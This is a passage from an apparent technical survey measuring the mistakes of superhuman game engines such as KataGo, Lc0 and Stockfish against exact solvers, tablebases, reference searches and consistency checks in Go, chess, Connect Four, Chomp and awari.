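Late in a game, though, the board often divides into regions with uncapturable stones between them. A move in one region then has no effect on the others. Müller (1999), in *Decomposition Search*, uses this to solve endgames that are far too long for an ordinary search. The solver works in four steps:

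1. It finds the stones that can never be captured and the territory they enclose. The points left over form the regions.
2. It searches each region separately, following every sequence of moves to the end and scoring the result.
3. It works backward from those scores to a value for the region.
4. It compares the moves available in all the regions and picks the one that improves the position most.

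If Black can move from a local position p to positions b₁ to bₙ, and White can move to w₁ to wₘ, the value is:

C(p) = { C(b₁), ..., C(bₙ) | C(w₁), ..., C(wₘ) }

The value has to cover both players' moves because either player may move twice in a row in one region while the other plays elsewhere. In slides with the same title, Müller (2000) gives the example {{0 | −2} | −3}, where negative scores favour White. If White plays there first, White gets three points. If Black plays first and White replies, White gets two. If White doesn't reply, Black can play there again and leave White with nothing. A search that made the players alternate within the region would miss that last outcome.

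Choosing between regions is easy when each can be settled in one move. Suppose three regions are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to whoever plays there first, and it is White's turn. White should take the 3, Black takes the 2, and White takes the 1, which puts White two points ahead. If White starts with the 2 instead, Black takes the 3, White takes the 1, and the players finish level.

A move's incentive is the improvement it brings. When one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver can play that move without further search. Sometimes there is no such move, for example when one move gains more immediately but another makes a bigger threat. The solver then searches only the best candidates.

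Müller compared the number of positions that this solver and a full-board alpha-beta search examined as a puzzle gained more regions:

| Regions | Contested points | Decomposition search | Alpha-beta search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 5,905 |
| 4 | 16 | 42 | 1,097,589 |
| 5 | 18 | 45 | 10,243,613 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 463,941,123 |

The solver took 1.1 seconds on puzzle C.11, which has 29 regions, 89 contested points and a 62-move solution. It works only when the regions are independent and the stones around them are safe. Müller notes that real endgames often mix this kind of calculation with undecided fights.

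### KataGo's moves in the puzzles

In *Analyzing KataGo*, Husna (2024) used this solver to grade KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo follows AlphaZero's design, with additions such as a network output that predicts the final score. It clearly plays better than any human. In *go lives*, a guest interviewed by Lantz calls it "100% superhuman" when describing its match against Shin Jinseo, the top human player.

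Other researchers had already beaten KataGo by training programs to exploit its weaknesses. According to Husna, those programs won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The endgame puzzles test KataGo differently, because nobody designed them to exploit its weaknesses.

They come from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Berlekamp once used the theory to beat a Japanese champion from a prepared endgame, then swapped colours and won again from the same position. In each of the book's 22 puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna also used three related sets:

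- 22 modified puzzles, with extra safe stones so that the solver can prove that the regions are independent;
- 126 positions from perfect games that the solver played out from nine of the modified puzzles;
- 371 positions from simplified versions of C.11.

Husna ran KataGo 1.12.4 with a strong network (18 blocks and 384 channels) and a weak one (6 blocks and 96 channels). KataGo measures its search budget in visits, which are roughly equivalent to Lc0's simulations. Its choices vary from run to run, so Husna averaged five runs. These are the shares of wrong moves, calculated from the average counts:

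| Set | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Modified puzzles | 64.5% | 59.1% | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| Perfect games | 21.6% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| C.11 versions | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The original and modified puzzles are the hardest because most have only one or two winning moves. Positions in the other two sets often have 4 to 10, and they get simpler as the solver plays each game out.

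A wrong move here is any move that gives up points. When White is to move, losing even one point turns the half-point win into a loss, so every wrong move is a mistake in the sense used for chess. But the two larger sets also include positions with Black to move, where Black is already losing and a wrong move only makes the defeat bigger. Neither network could solve one of these positions, from the C.11 set, with any amount of search.

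The policy sometimes made large errors. In the modified version of puzzle C.22, the strong network gave a losing move a probability 49 percentage points higher than that of the only winning move. Husna and Müller (2025) say in *Analysing KataGo* that the network has not learned the relative values of such moves and often ranks a simple capture above a move worth slightly more. The weak network made an error even in a position with only three contested points.

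KataGo also found winning moves more reliably than it found the strongest ones. In the perfect-game positions where one incentive was clearly best, the strong network with 100 visits kept the best possible result 97.6% of the time but chose a move with the best incentive only 85% of the time. As with slow wins in chess, the weaker move often did not change the result.

### Small gains from longer searches

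Husna then doubled the search budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. With the weak network, KataGo improved slowly and solved only about 60% of the original and modified puzzles at the largest budget. With the strong network, the number of wrong moves fell at first, then rose.

The rise may not mean much, because each puzzle counts for 4.5 percentage points in a set of 22 and Husna reports large differences between runs. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo sometimes found the right move by chance, even with long searches. Still, the contrast with chess is large, since each doubling from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut the strong network's mistakes almost threefold in Haque's four-piece endings.

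KataGo never solved the original puzzle C.3, even with more than 200,000 visits. The policy gave the only winning move, K1, a probability of 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The search switched between these three, then spent nearly all its effort on one of them, F11, after 25,600 visits. Haque and colleagues report that KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at about 30% to 34%, when the true figure was 100%. The search could not separate K1 from the losing moves because it rated all of them as probable losses.

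In the modified version of C.11, KataGo made the opposite error and rated losing moves as highly as winning ones. Its search chose one of the four winning moves after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move, C5, with more visits. Lc0 also switched away from correct moves in some of the chess positions that Haque traced, though in several of those a longer search eventually corrected the error.

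### Matches against the solver

A single wrong move can lose a half-point lead, so Husna also had KataGo play whole endgames against the solver. The matches began from 120 of the perfect-game positions, each with at least five contested points. White wins each one by half a point with perfect play. Playing White, the solver won all 120, while KataGo, with the strong network and 100 visits per move, won 109 and lost 11. Husna and Müller report the same success rate, 90.8%, but give the budget as 500 visits.

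KataGo must have made at least one mistake in each of the 11 losses. It had chosen a wrong move in only 1.7% of the positions in the earlier test, but it lost 9.2% of the matches because it had to get every move right to win one. The 120 positions come from only nine games, so the same difficulty could have caused several losses. In 333 further matches from the C.11 versions, KataGo won every time as White.

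One of the losses began from a simple position on a 9 by 9 board. Husna suggests that long corridors, narrow strips of empty points between safe stones, may have caused KataGo to make mistakes. Moves in different corridors can have very similar values, and White led by only half a point, so playing them in the wrong order would lose the game.

### Connect Four and Chomp

In smaller games, play can be tested from the first move to the last. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Connect Four and Chomp. These were small research systems, and each Chomp agent learned from only 7,000 games against itself and each Connect Four agent from 14,000. Kong and colleagues describe the agents' play as strong but report no matches against people or other programs.

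In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

An exact solver for Chomp gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative integer not assigned to any position reachable in one move. The position with only the losing square left has the number 0. A row of two squares has the number 1 because the player can move to 0, and a row of three has the number 2 because the player can move to 0 or 1. A position is lost for the player to move if its number is 0 and won otherwise, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent at 0.

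Kong and colleagues measured how often an agent's move matched one of the solver's best moves. In Chomp, they counted only won positions, so every miss is a mistake. The Connect Four measure is stricter because the solver's score drops by one for each extra turn a win takes. A slower win therefore counts as a miss, as does a quicker loss in a lost position.

They then trained a second group of agents with an added signal from the solver. In addition to the usual training, they rewarded the policy head for giving high probability to the solver's best moves. The search itself did not change. The table shows how often each kind of agent matched the solver:

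| Game | Full games, standard | Full games, added signal | Sampled positions, standard | Sampled positions, added signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

Each full-game figure comes from 60 games, with agents from three training runs. None of the standard agents played a perfect game on these boards. With the added signal, the agents played perfectly in all 60 games on the larger Chomp board, 34 of 60 on the smaller one, and none in Connect Four. The percentages for sampled positions are rough because they rest on only 34 to 56 positions per game, reached through random legal moves.

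On the larger Chomp board, the improved agents played perfectly from the normal starting position but made mistakes in about one in six of the sampled positions. An agent can therefore play perfectly from the start and still make mistakes in positions those games never reach.

The standard agent played perfectly in the games shown on square Chomp boards. On these boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirroring the opponent's every move. The recorded games follow this pattern. On the other rectangular boards, where no such simple rule exists, the agent's first move was already a mistake.

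Training on the results of self-play may have contributed to the errors. In 14.4% of the lost positions in the standard agent's Connect Four games, the losing player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake, and those positions were labelled as wins in training. But the share was 17.4% for the agent with the added signal, which played better, so these false labels cannot explain the whole difference.

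### Correct moves with wrong values

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check a network on every legal position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, using a tiny AlphaZero agent that ran 25 simulations per move. The agent learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong.

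The error was measured as (z − v)², where z is the true result (1, 0 or −1) and v is the network's estimate. The maximum is 4, and an error above 1 means that the network predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The reported figures imply that the network was confidently wrong, with an error above 3, in about 4% of positions. In one example, the policy picked an immediately winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

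The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. Haque had suggested a similar explanation for Lc0's raw-policy mistakes. When Grupen and colleagues had training games start from random positions instead, so that training covered the whole game, errors above 3 disappeared. This supports Haque's explanation, although the game is far simpler and the errors were in the value head rather than the policy.

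Grupen and colleagues also searched for bad estimates in Connect Four by making an agent play its lowest-rated moves. They found 52,768 endgame positions with an error above 1. Since they collected only positions with large errors, this count is not an error rate. It does show that the problem also occurs in a larger game, again with a small network and only 50 simulations per move in training.

### Champion programs in awari

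Researchers had graded champion programs against perfect play in a solved game long before AlphaZero. In awari, an African board game, players move 48 stones around 12 pits and try to capture more than half the stones. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) worked backward through all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on 144 processors and found that perfect play leads to a draw.

They then checked the eight games between the programs MARVIN and SOFTWARI at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. MARVIN chose a best move 82% of the time and SOFTWARI 87%, although experts had expected nearly perfect play. MARVIN won the final game despite playing 13 wrong moves.

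A move counts as wrong here if it leads to fewer captures than the best move, even if the result of the game stays the same. MARVIN lost an average of 0.27 stones per move and SOFTWARI 0.25. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to their database by about 27 to 21. All these errors came early, because both programs had exact databases for positions with 34 or fewer stones and the games stopped there. MARVIN and SOFTWARI were the leading awari programs of their day, but Romein and Bal do not report how the programs compared with the best human players.

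### Why search helped less in Go

Of the programs tested in these other games, only KataGo is known to be superhuman. Its results show that a superhuman program outside chess can also make mistakes in positions with exact answers, and that search does not always correct them. The smaller agents trained with AlphaZero's method also made errors, but a larger network with more training might not make the same ones.

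The choice of positions may explain part of the contrast with chess. Haque tested every multi-outcome position in the four-piece endings, most of which were easy enough for the raw policy to get right, whereas Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their puzzles to be difficult. The gains from search would also look small in chess if a test included only the hardest positions. For the same reason, KataGo's 26% error rate on the original puzzles does not mean that it plays endgames thousands of times worse than Lc0.

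Differences between the games probably matter too. A chess search often reaches a checkmate or the loss of a queen, which the value head can evaluate easily. In these Go puzzles, the result depends on half a point spread over many regions, and no single move makes the winner obvious. KataGo also searches the whole board at once, so the number of possible move orders grows as rapidly as it did for alpha-beta search, which failed for this reason in Müller's comparison. Testing KataGo on ordinary endgames that happen to split into independent regions would help separate these two explanations.

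## Deeper search and consistency checks where no tablebase exists

Most positions in a chess game have more than seven pieces, so tablebases cannot grade the moves played in them. Researchers usually grade these moves with a reference search, which runs longer or uses a stronger engine. The reference search can also be wrong, but researchers can measure how often it misses mistakes by testing it on positions that tablebases cover.

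### How a reference search grades a move

The judging engine first evaluates the position and gets a value v for its own preferred move. If the player chose a different move, the engine evaluates the position after that move from the same player's point of view and gets a value v′. The loss is v − v′, and the move counts as an error if the loss is large enough. For example, if White is ahead by 120 centipawns before the move and by 10 after it, the loss is 110 centipawns.

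The same loss in centipawns can matter a lot in one position and very little in another. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared Stockfish's evaluations with the results of 10,317 tournament games between humans. When the player to move was ahead by v centipawns, the player's average score was close to:

expected score = 0.9837 / (1 + 1.03457 × e^(−0.0078v))

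On this curve, a player loses about 18 percentage points when the evaluation drops from 100 centipawns to 0, but only about 2 when it drops from 500 to 400.

Some researchers define errors by the loss in winning chances. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses Stockfish 17 at depth 20 and takes its thresholds from Lichess. A loss of 10 percentage points counts as an "inaccuracy", 20 as a "mistake" and 30 as a "blunder".

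These labels do not correspond to mistakes in the tablebase sense. A move can lower the judge's estimate by 20 points and still keep a theoretical win, while a move that gives up a win can barely change the estimate. In the KPkp position that Haque traced, Lc0's value head rated the winning and drawing moves only 0.04 apart on a scale from −1 to 1, or 2 percentage points of expected score.

### Strong engines judged by other engines

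Few studies seem to have used this method on superhuman engines, and their results are hard to compare with tablebase error rates. Regan and colleagues graded the human games with four engines, at depths from 13 for Rybka 3 to 19 for Stockfish. They estimate that each engine played at a rating of about 2700 at these depths. Stockfish's values were about 1.5 times as large as those of the other engines, so a fixed threshold in centipawns would flag more errors when Stockfish graded the games.

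Regan and colleagues also used Rybka 3 at depth 13 to analyse 84 games between engines from 2007 and 2008. They converted the results into a rating instead of an error rate, and estimated that the engines had played at 2985, or 3056 when moves after move 60 were excluded. Rybka at this depth was therefore probably weaker than the engines it was evaluating, so when it rated a move as a mistake, its evaluation may have been wrong. They distinguish this kind of judgment from a blunder, whose harm becomes clear within a fairly short line of play.

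*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) graded Lc0 with a second copy of the same engine. The first copy played with 1,500 nodes per move, at a strength of about 3050 Elo, and the second used the same network and settings to estimate the winning chances. The second copy was somewhat stronger in practice because it evaluated each position several times and reused stored results, which had the same effect as searching more nodes.

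Lan, Zhang and colleagues used a reference search to look for errors in Go that even beginners would recognise (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, 2022). They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should not affect the outcome. An "examiner", a strong program running 800 simulations, checked that the added stones left the winning chances nearly unchanged. If the program under test then chose a move that the examiner rated much worse, they counted an error.

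With two added stones and 50 simulations per move, KataGo made such an error in at least one modified position from 58% of the games. The researchers searched each game for positions that would cause trouble, so this is not an error rate for ordinary play. Amateur players reviewed the errors and confirmed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of cases. The other 10% may include false alarms or errors too subtle for an amateur to see.

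### How many mistakes a reference search would miss

Haque's mistake counts make it possible to estimate how well a reference search works, although Haque did not do this calculation. Suppose Lc0 plays with 400 simulations per move, and a search of 1,600 simulations with the same network judges its choices. The judge will usually miss a mistake if it would make one in the same position. The miss rate is then roughly:

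miss rate = positions wrong at both budgets / positions wrong at 400 simulations

Haque does not report how many positions were wrong at both budgets, but does report that when a deeper search is wrong, the smaller searches are usually wrong too. If that were true of every mistake at 1,600 simulations, the judge would miss 89 of the 714 four-piece mistakes, or about 12%, and about 32% of the mistakes in the KQRkq sample.

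The same calculation works for other players and judges:

| Positions and network | Player | Judge | Player's mistakes | Judge's mistakes | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces, strong | Raw policy | 1,600 simulations | 47,581 | 89 | 0.2% |
| Four pieces, strong | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 714 | 249 | 35% |
| Four pieces, strong | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations | 714 | 89 | 12% |
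| Four pieces, weak | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations | 171,936 | 79,991 | 47% |
| KQRkq sample, strong | Raw policy | 1,600 simulations | about 15,430 | about 230 | 1.5% |
| KQRkq sample, strong | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | about 710 | about 430 | 60% |
| KQRkq sample, strong | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations | about 710 | about 230 | 32% |

A reference search catches nearly all the mistakes of a much weaker player, such as the raw policy. It misses far more mistakes when the player also searches and the reference search runs only two or four times as long. This makes the strongest engines hard to grade, because it is hard to find a much stronger reference.

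All these rates assume that the player also made all of the judge's mistakes. The true rates could be lower, since Haque says only that this is usually the case. If the player shared half of the judge's mistakes, the miss rates at 1,600 simulations would be 6% for four pieces and 16% for KQRkq. Haque's remark is also about the smaller endings, so applying it to KQRkq is a further assumption. The four-piece rate is an average, and the rates for individual endings range from 2% in KQkr to 31% in KPkq, although the KPkq figure comes from only 13 mistakes.

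Overlapping mistakes only roughly indicate which errors a judge would miss. The judge might choose a different wrong move and still mark down the player's move. It might also find the right move but score the player's move too close to it to count as an error.

False alarms could distort the results even more, because strong engines make few mistakes. With 400 simulations, Lc0 chose a correct move in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of those moves, it would produce about 2,060 false alarms. Even if it caught 625 of Lc0's 714 mistakes, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

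Researchers could use tablebases to measure how often the judging engine misses errors and how often it flags sound moves as errors. They would turn off the engine's tablebase access, have it grade moves in endings with up to seven pieces, and compare its verdicts with the exact results at each threshold and search budget. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a modern engine.

### Judges with the same blind spots

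A longer search with the same network relies on the same value head, so as a judge it will tend to accept a wrong move for the same reason the player chose it. In the KPkr position that Haque traced, a judge with 10,000 simulations would still have accepted the drawing move Kc3. In the KQRkq position, the search preferred a drawing move until 80,187 simulations.

In the extreme case, the engine that checks the moves is identical to the one that played them. If an engine always chooses the same move in the same position, as Lc0 did in Haque's test, a second copy with the same search limit will choose the same moves, and the measured error rate will be zero however many mistakes the engine makes. A copy that searches longer or reuses earlier results can catch some of these mistakes but not all.

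Lan and colleagues found a partial solution for their Go positions. Because the added stones might cause errors in the examiner as well as the program under test, they took the examiner's best move from the original position, played it in the modified position, and had the examiner evaluate the result. If this value was higher than the one from the examiner's own search, they used it instead.

In this way, a program can catch its own errors even when the examiner uses the same network. But the hint works only when the program already plays a nearly identical position well, and most middlegame positions have no such counterpart.

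Another option is to check moves with an engine of a different design. *Matilda* (2026) takes move evaluations from both Stockfish and Lc0 because they search and evaluate positions differently. Stockfish is also stronger than Lc0, which helps when checking Lc0's moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3652 and Lc0 at 3444, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 77% against Lc0. Stockfish's own moves are harder to check, because Lc0 is weaker and a longer Stockfish search would make many of the same errors.

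The two engines' errors are correlated even when their designs differ, because some positions are hard for any engine. Suppose the player and the judge each choose wrongly in 1 position out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, the judge would miss only 0.1% of the player's mistakes. But if all the errors fell in the hardest 1% of positions, each engine would be wrong in 10% of those, and the judge would miss about 10% of the player's mistakes, even if the engines had no design or training data in common.

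Stockfish 19 was also trained on Lc0's evaluations, so the two engines are more likely to share errors. The records from the 2023 comparison by Sadmine and colleagues could be used to count how often both engines made a mistake in the same position, but a new test with current versions would be more informative.

The four engines that Regan and colleagues used as judges agreed on the broad pattern that humans lose more per move when the game is unbalanced. But many human errors are large, so this agreement is weak evidence that engines would also agree about the rarer errors of a superhuman engine.

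Tablebases would help the judge in positions with slightly more than seven pieces, where captures soon lead to exact results. The judge can then prove that a move was a mistake if every relevant line ends in a known result, such as checkmate or a tablebase position. With many pieces left, most lines stop before reaching such a result, so the verdict remains an estimate.

### Checking an engine's evaluations for consistency

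A different approach needs no judge at all. If two positions must have the same result, an engine should give them the same evaluation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea to Lc0 0.29 with 400 nodes per position. They used four checks:

- Playing the only legal move should not change the evaluation.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
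- Swapping the colours and flipping the board should not change it.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little.

They ran three of the checks on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, each with at least ten pieces. They generated 200,000 pawnless positions for the rotations and reflections. On Lc0's scale from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

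Lc0's evaluation shifted by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). The rate was 0.09% for rotations and reflections, 0.01% for forced moves and less than 0.01% for swapped colours. Lc0 passes the colour check almost automatically because it encodes the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the network receives nearly the same input for both versions of a position.

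In one position from a master game, Lc0 gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving the rook to e8. That move allowed White to mate, and Lc0's estimate of Black's chances fell to 0% after it was made.

Longer searches made the evaluations more consistent. These are the shares of positions in which the evaluation changed by more than each threshold after the recommended move:

| Nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
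|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | less than 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |

When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. That is a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9 per doubling, similar to the drop in Haque's KQRkq mistakes. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Haque's mistakes are wrong moves and these failures are changes in evaluation.

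Random sampling can also understate an engine's inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined positions to find larger differences between the engine's evaluations of a board and its rotation. With 1,600 nodes, the difference exceeded 0.5 for 0.05% of positions in a random sample, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% in three runs of the algorithm.

### What an inconsistency proves

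When two evaluations are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. If Lc0 values a position at 0.7 and its mirror image at 0.1, at least one value must be off by 0.3 or more, whatever the true result. This conclusion doesn't rely on a reference evaluation, so it is more certain than one based on a reference search.

A change in evaluation does not by itself show that the move was a mistake. A player with only one legal move cannot make a mistake, however much the evaluation changes. After a recommended move, the evaluation can also rise, or it can fall even though every other move was just as bad. Even the rook move to e8 is not fully proven to be a mistake in the tablebase sense. The mate shows that Black is lost after it, but a proof would also have to show that another move would have saved the game.

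An engine can also be consistently wrong. If it values a drawn position at 0.9 both before and after its move, it passes the check. An engine with a low failure rate may therefore still make many errors that the check misses.

The results for Stockfish 15.1 show how loosely consistency is connected to playing strength. Fluri and colleagues tested it with NNUE and with its older handwritten evaluation, which the table calls "classical". The percentages are the shares of positions with a difference above 0.5:

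| Evaluation | Nodes | Recommended moves | Forced moves | Rotations and reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNUE | 81,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Classical | 81,000 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Classical | 4,100,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Fluri and colleagues matched two versions of Stockfish to Lc0's strength, the NNUE version with 81,000 nodes and the classical version with 4.1 million. The two were therefore about equally strong, but the classical version was much more consistent. With 81,000 nodes each, they had almost the same failure rate for recommended moves, even though the NNUE version would win a large majority of games between them. Stockfish's failure rates are not comparable with Lc0's because the two engines use different scales.

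In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test that had compared evaluations of equivalent positions, and concluded that this kind of testing is "not yet an effective technique" for finding faults in Stockfish. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Stockfish was much more consistent when they used deeper searches and positions from real games. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

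Tablebases could show how often an inconsistency accompanies a real mistake. Haque suggests future tests of Lc0 on symmetric endgame positions. The pawnless positions that Fluri and colleagues generated have eight pieces each, one more than the complete tablebases cover. De Man's new generator could in principle solve them, and the results would show which evaluations were wrong and whether any of the engine's moves turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

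## Arguments for and against extending the error rates to unsolved positions

Haque's error rates for Lc0 cover positions with up to five pieces, but a game of chess starts with 32. Some evidence suggests that Lc0 also makes mistakes in positions with more than five pieces, perhaps much more often than in the tested ones. However, most of the tested positions would never come up in a game, and Lc0 may have been trained differently on late endings than on the rest of the game.

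### Projecting the rates to more pieces

Haque found that Lc0 0.27, using 1,600 simulations, had an error rate of 0.0004% with four pieces and 0.028% in the five-piece ending KQRkq. If each added piece raised the error rate by the same factor, Lc0 would make mistakes very often in a middlegame with 20 pieces.

The table below shows what would happen if each further piece multiplied the error rate by the same factor as the fifth:

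| Search budget | Four pieces | KQRkq | Factor | Projection for six | Projection for seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 0.23% | 1.86% | 8 | 15% | over 100% |
| 400 simulations | 0.0035% | 0.086% | 25 | 2.1% | 53% |
| 800 simulations | 0.0012% | 0.052% | 43 | 2.2% | 94% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0.0004% | 0.028% | 65 | 1.8% | over 100% |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the trend must break down by seven pieces, if not before. Under the projections, 800 simulations would also lead to almost twice as many mistakes as 400 with seven pieces, although the longer search made fewer mistakes in both sets of positions used for the projection. Multiplying the odds of a mistake instead of the rate would keep the result below 100%, but Lc0 would still choose wrongly in about 54% of seven-piece positions with 1,600 simulations, which is implausible for a superhuman engine in such simple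 endings.

The raw policy's error rate did not grow by a constant factor with each added piece, even in the endgames Haque measured. It rose 25-fold from three pieces to four, but only 8-fold from four pieces to the five-piece endgame KQRkq.

KQRkq is also only one ending, and a hard one. Sadmine and colleagues tested Lc0 and Stockfish without search on six other five-piece endings, and their counts show a much smaller rise. Over won and drawn positions together, Lc0's error rate rose from 0.88% with four pieces to 1.7% with five, and Stockfish's rose from 1.5% to 1.6%.

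Sometimes an extra piece even made the task easier. These are the combined error rates for king and rook against king and pawn, and for three endings that add one white piece:

| Ending | Lc0 | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| KRkp | 1.69% | 3.70% |
| KRBkp | 1.27% | 1.01% |
| KRNkp | 1.86% | 1.55% |
| KQRkp | 1.21% | 0.27% |

With only a rook, White often needs exact timing to stop the pawn, and an extra piece usually provides more ways to win. Part of the drop may also come from including positions in which no mistake was possible. Even so, difficulty seems to depend at least as much on which pieces are on the board as on how many there are. In most middlegames, both sides have several pieces and many pawns, and none of the tested endings shows what the error rates would be in such positions.

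### Games that both sides win

Self-play games also prove, without a tablebase, that the engine makes mistakes. Perfect play from a given position always gives the same result, but Haque and colleagues point to mixed results in the engine's self-play games.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of games that contain a mistake. Suppose an engine plays itself 100 times from one position, and White wins 25 games, Black wins 15 and 60 end in draws. If the position is a theoretical draw, all 40 decisive games contain a mistake. If White should win, the 75 games that White didn't win contain a mistake, and if Black should win, the 85 games that Black didn't win do. At least 40 games therefore contain a mistake, whatever the true result. In general, the minimum is the total number of games minus the number that ended in the most common result.

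At 120 plies per game, the example would contain at least 40 mistakes in 12,000 moves, or 0.33%. Game results set no useful upper limit. Two mistakes in the same game can cancel out, and a draw may contain as many mistakes as a decisive game. The results also don't show where the mistakes occurred, so all 40 could have been in the opening or in endings that tablebases already cover.

The games must start from the same position because different openings can have different true results. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes an opening from which White won both games when Stockfish and Lc0 swapped colours. AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 77.3% in one line of that opening, so White may have been winning from the start, and the two wins do not prove that either engine made a mistake.

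Pairs of games like these can still provide evidence when one engine scores better overall. An engine that makes no mistakes cannot lose a pair, because an opening that is lost with one colour is won with the other. In the 2024 final of TCEC Season 26, Stockfish beat Lc0 with 31 wins, 17 losses and 52 draws, according to "Leela Chess Zero". If the engines played each opening twice with the colours swapped, Lc0 must have lost at least 7 pairs, since each pair can add at most 2 to Stockfish's margin of 14 wins.

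Lc0 must then have made at least 7 mistakes in the 100 games, and possibly far more, assuming the organisers correctly scored any games they stopped early. It was playing at full tournament strength, with a much newer network than Haque's.

Lc0's training games are weaker evidence. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs* explains that training data must include weaker moves so that the network learns to avoid and exploit them. When White wins some of these games and Black wins others, the decisive mistakes may be ones the engine would not make in a serious game. But any self-play test needs some randomness, because an engine that always chose the same move in the same position would play the same game every time.

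### Positions that rarely occur in games

The main argument against extending the rates is that a complete set of endgame positions consists mostly of ones that good players would never reach. The partial eight-piece tables from Lichess contain only 1.3% of the legal positions with eight pieces but about half of the endings that arise in practice, so an average position in the tables is roughly 75 times as likely to come up as one outside them.

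A middlegame may also be more forgiving than an endgame. If 20 of 35 legal moves keep a draw, an engine can misjudge the position badly and still play a correct move. In the KQRkq position where Lc0 needed more than 80,000 simulations, only two of five moves won. But in other middlegames only one move holds the draw, and without exact results nobody can measure how common each kind is.

Changing the mix of endings alone would not greatly increase Haque's four-piece error rate. KPkp had the highest rate, 0.0011% at 1,600 simulations. Even if every four-piece ending in real games were KPkp, the average would be only about 2.5 times as high. The mix of positions within each ending could matter more.

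On the other hand, one would expect an engine's hidden errors to be in rare positions. Lc0's raw policy did worse at decision depths with few positions, and the genetic algorithm in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random sampling. But the link between rare depths and errors disappeared once Lc0 could search, so the case for testing rare positions is stronger for the network alone than for the whole engine.

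The right set of positions depends on the purpose of the test. An estimate of how many mistakes an engine makes in tournaments should give most weight to common positions. Rare positions matter more in a test of whether an opponent could exploit the engine, because that opponent would try to steer the game towards them.

### How Lc0's training treats late endings

Lc0's developers can stop training games before the late endgame or use tablebases to correct the games' results. Both practices affect how well the network plays the endings in Haque's test.

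A forum thread called *How to follow test20 experiment* mentions a resign threshold in T20, a training run from 2018. Such a threshold ends a game when one side's chances look poor enough. Many one-sided games would end before reaching positions with only a few pieces, so the network would get less practice in late endings.

In the trial of tablebase correction that killrducky described, once five or fewer pieces were left, each further capture or pawn move set the result only for the positions since the previous capture or pawn move.

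This procedure can still leave wrong results inside the endings. Suppose White has a winning position with a rook against a pawn but lets the pawn promote, and the new queen wins for Black. The server would mark every position since the previous pawn move as lost for White, including those before the mistake, when White was winning. The correction is most useful for positions before the ending begins.

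Leela Chess Zero later used larger tablebases. The project's *What's going on with training* (2019) reports that the network that won TCEC Season 15 had extra training with corrections from seven-piece tablebases.

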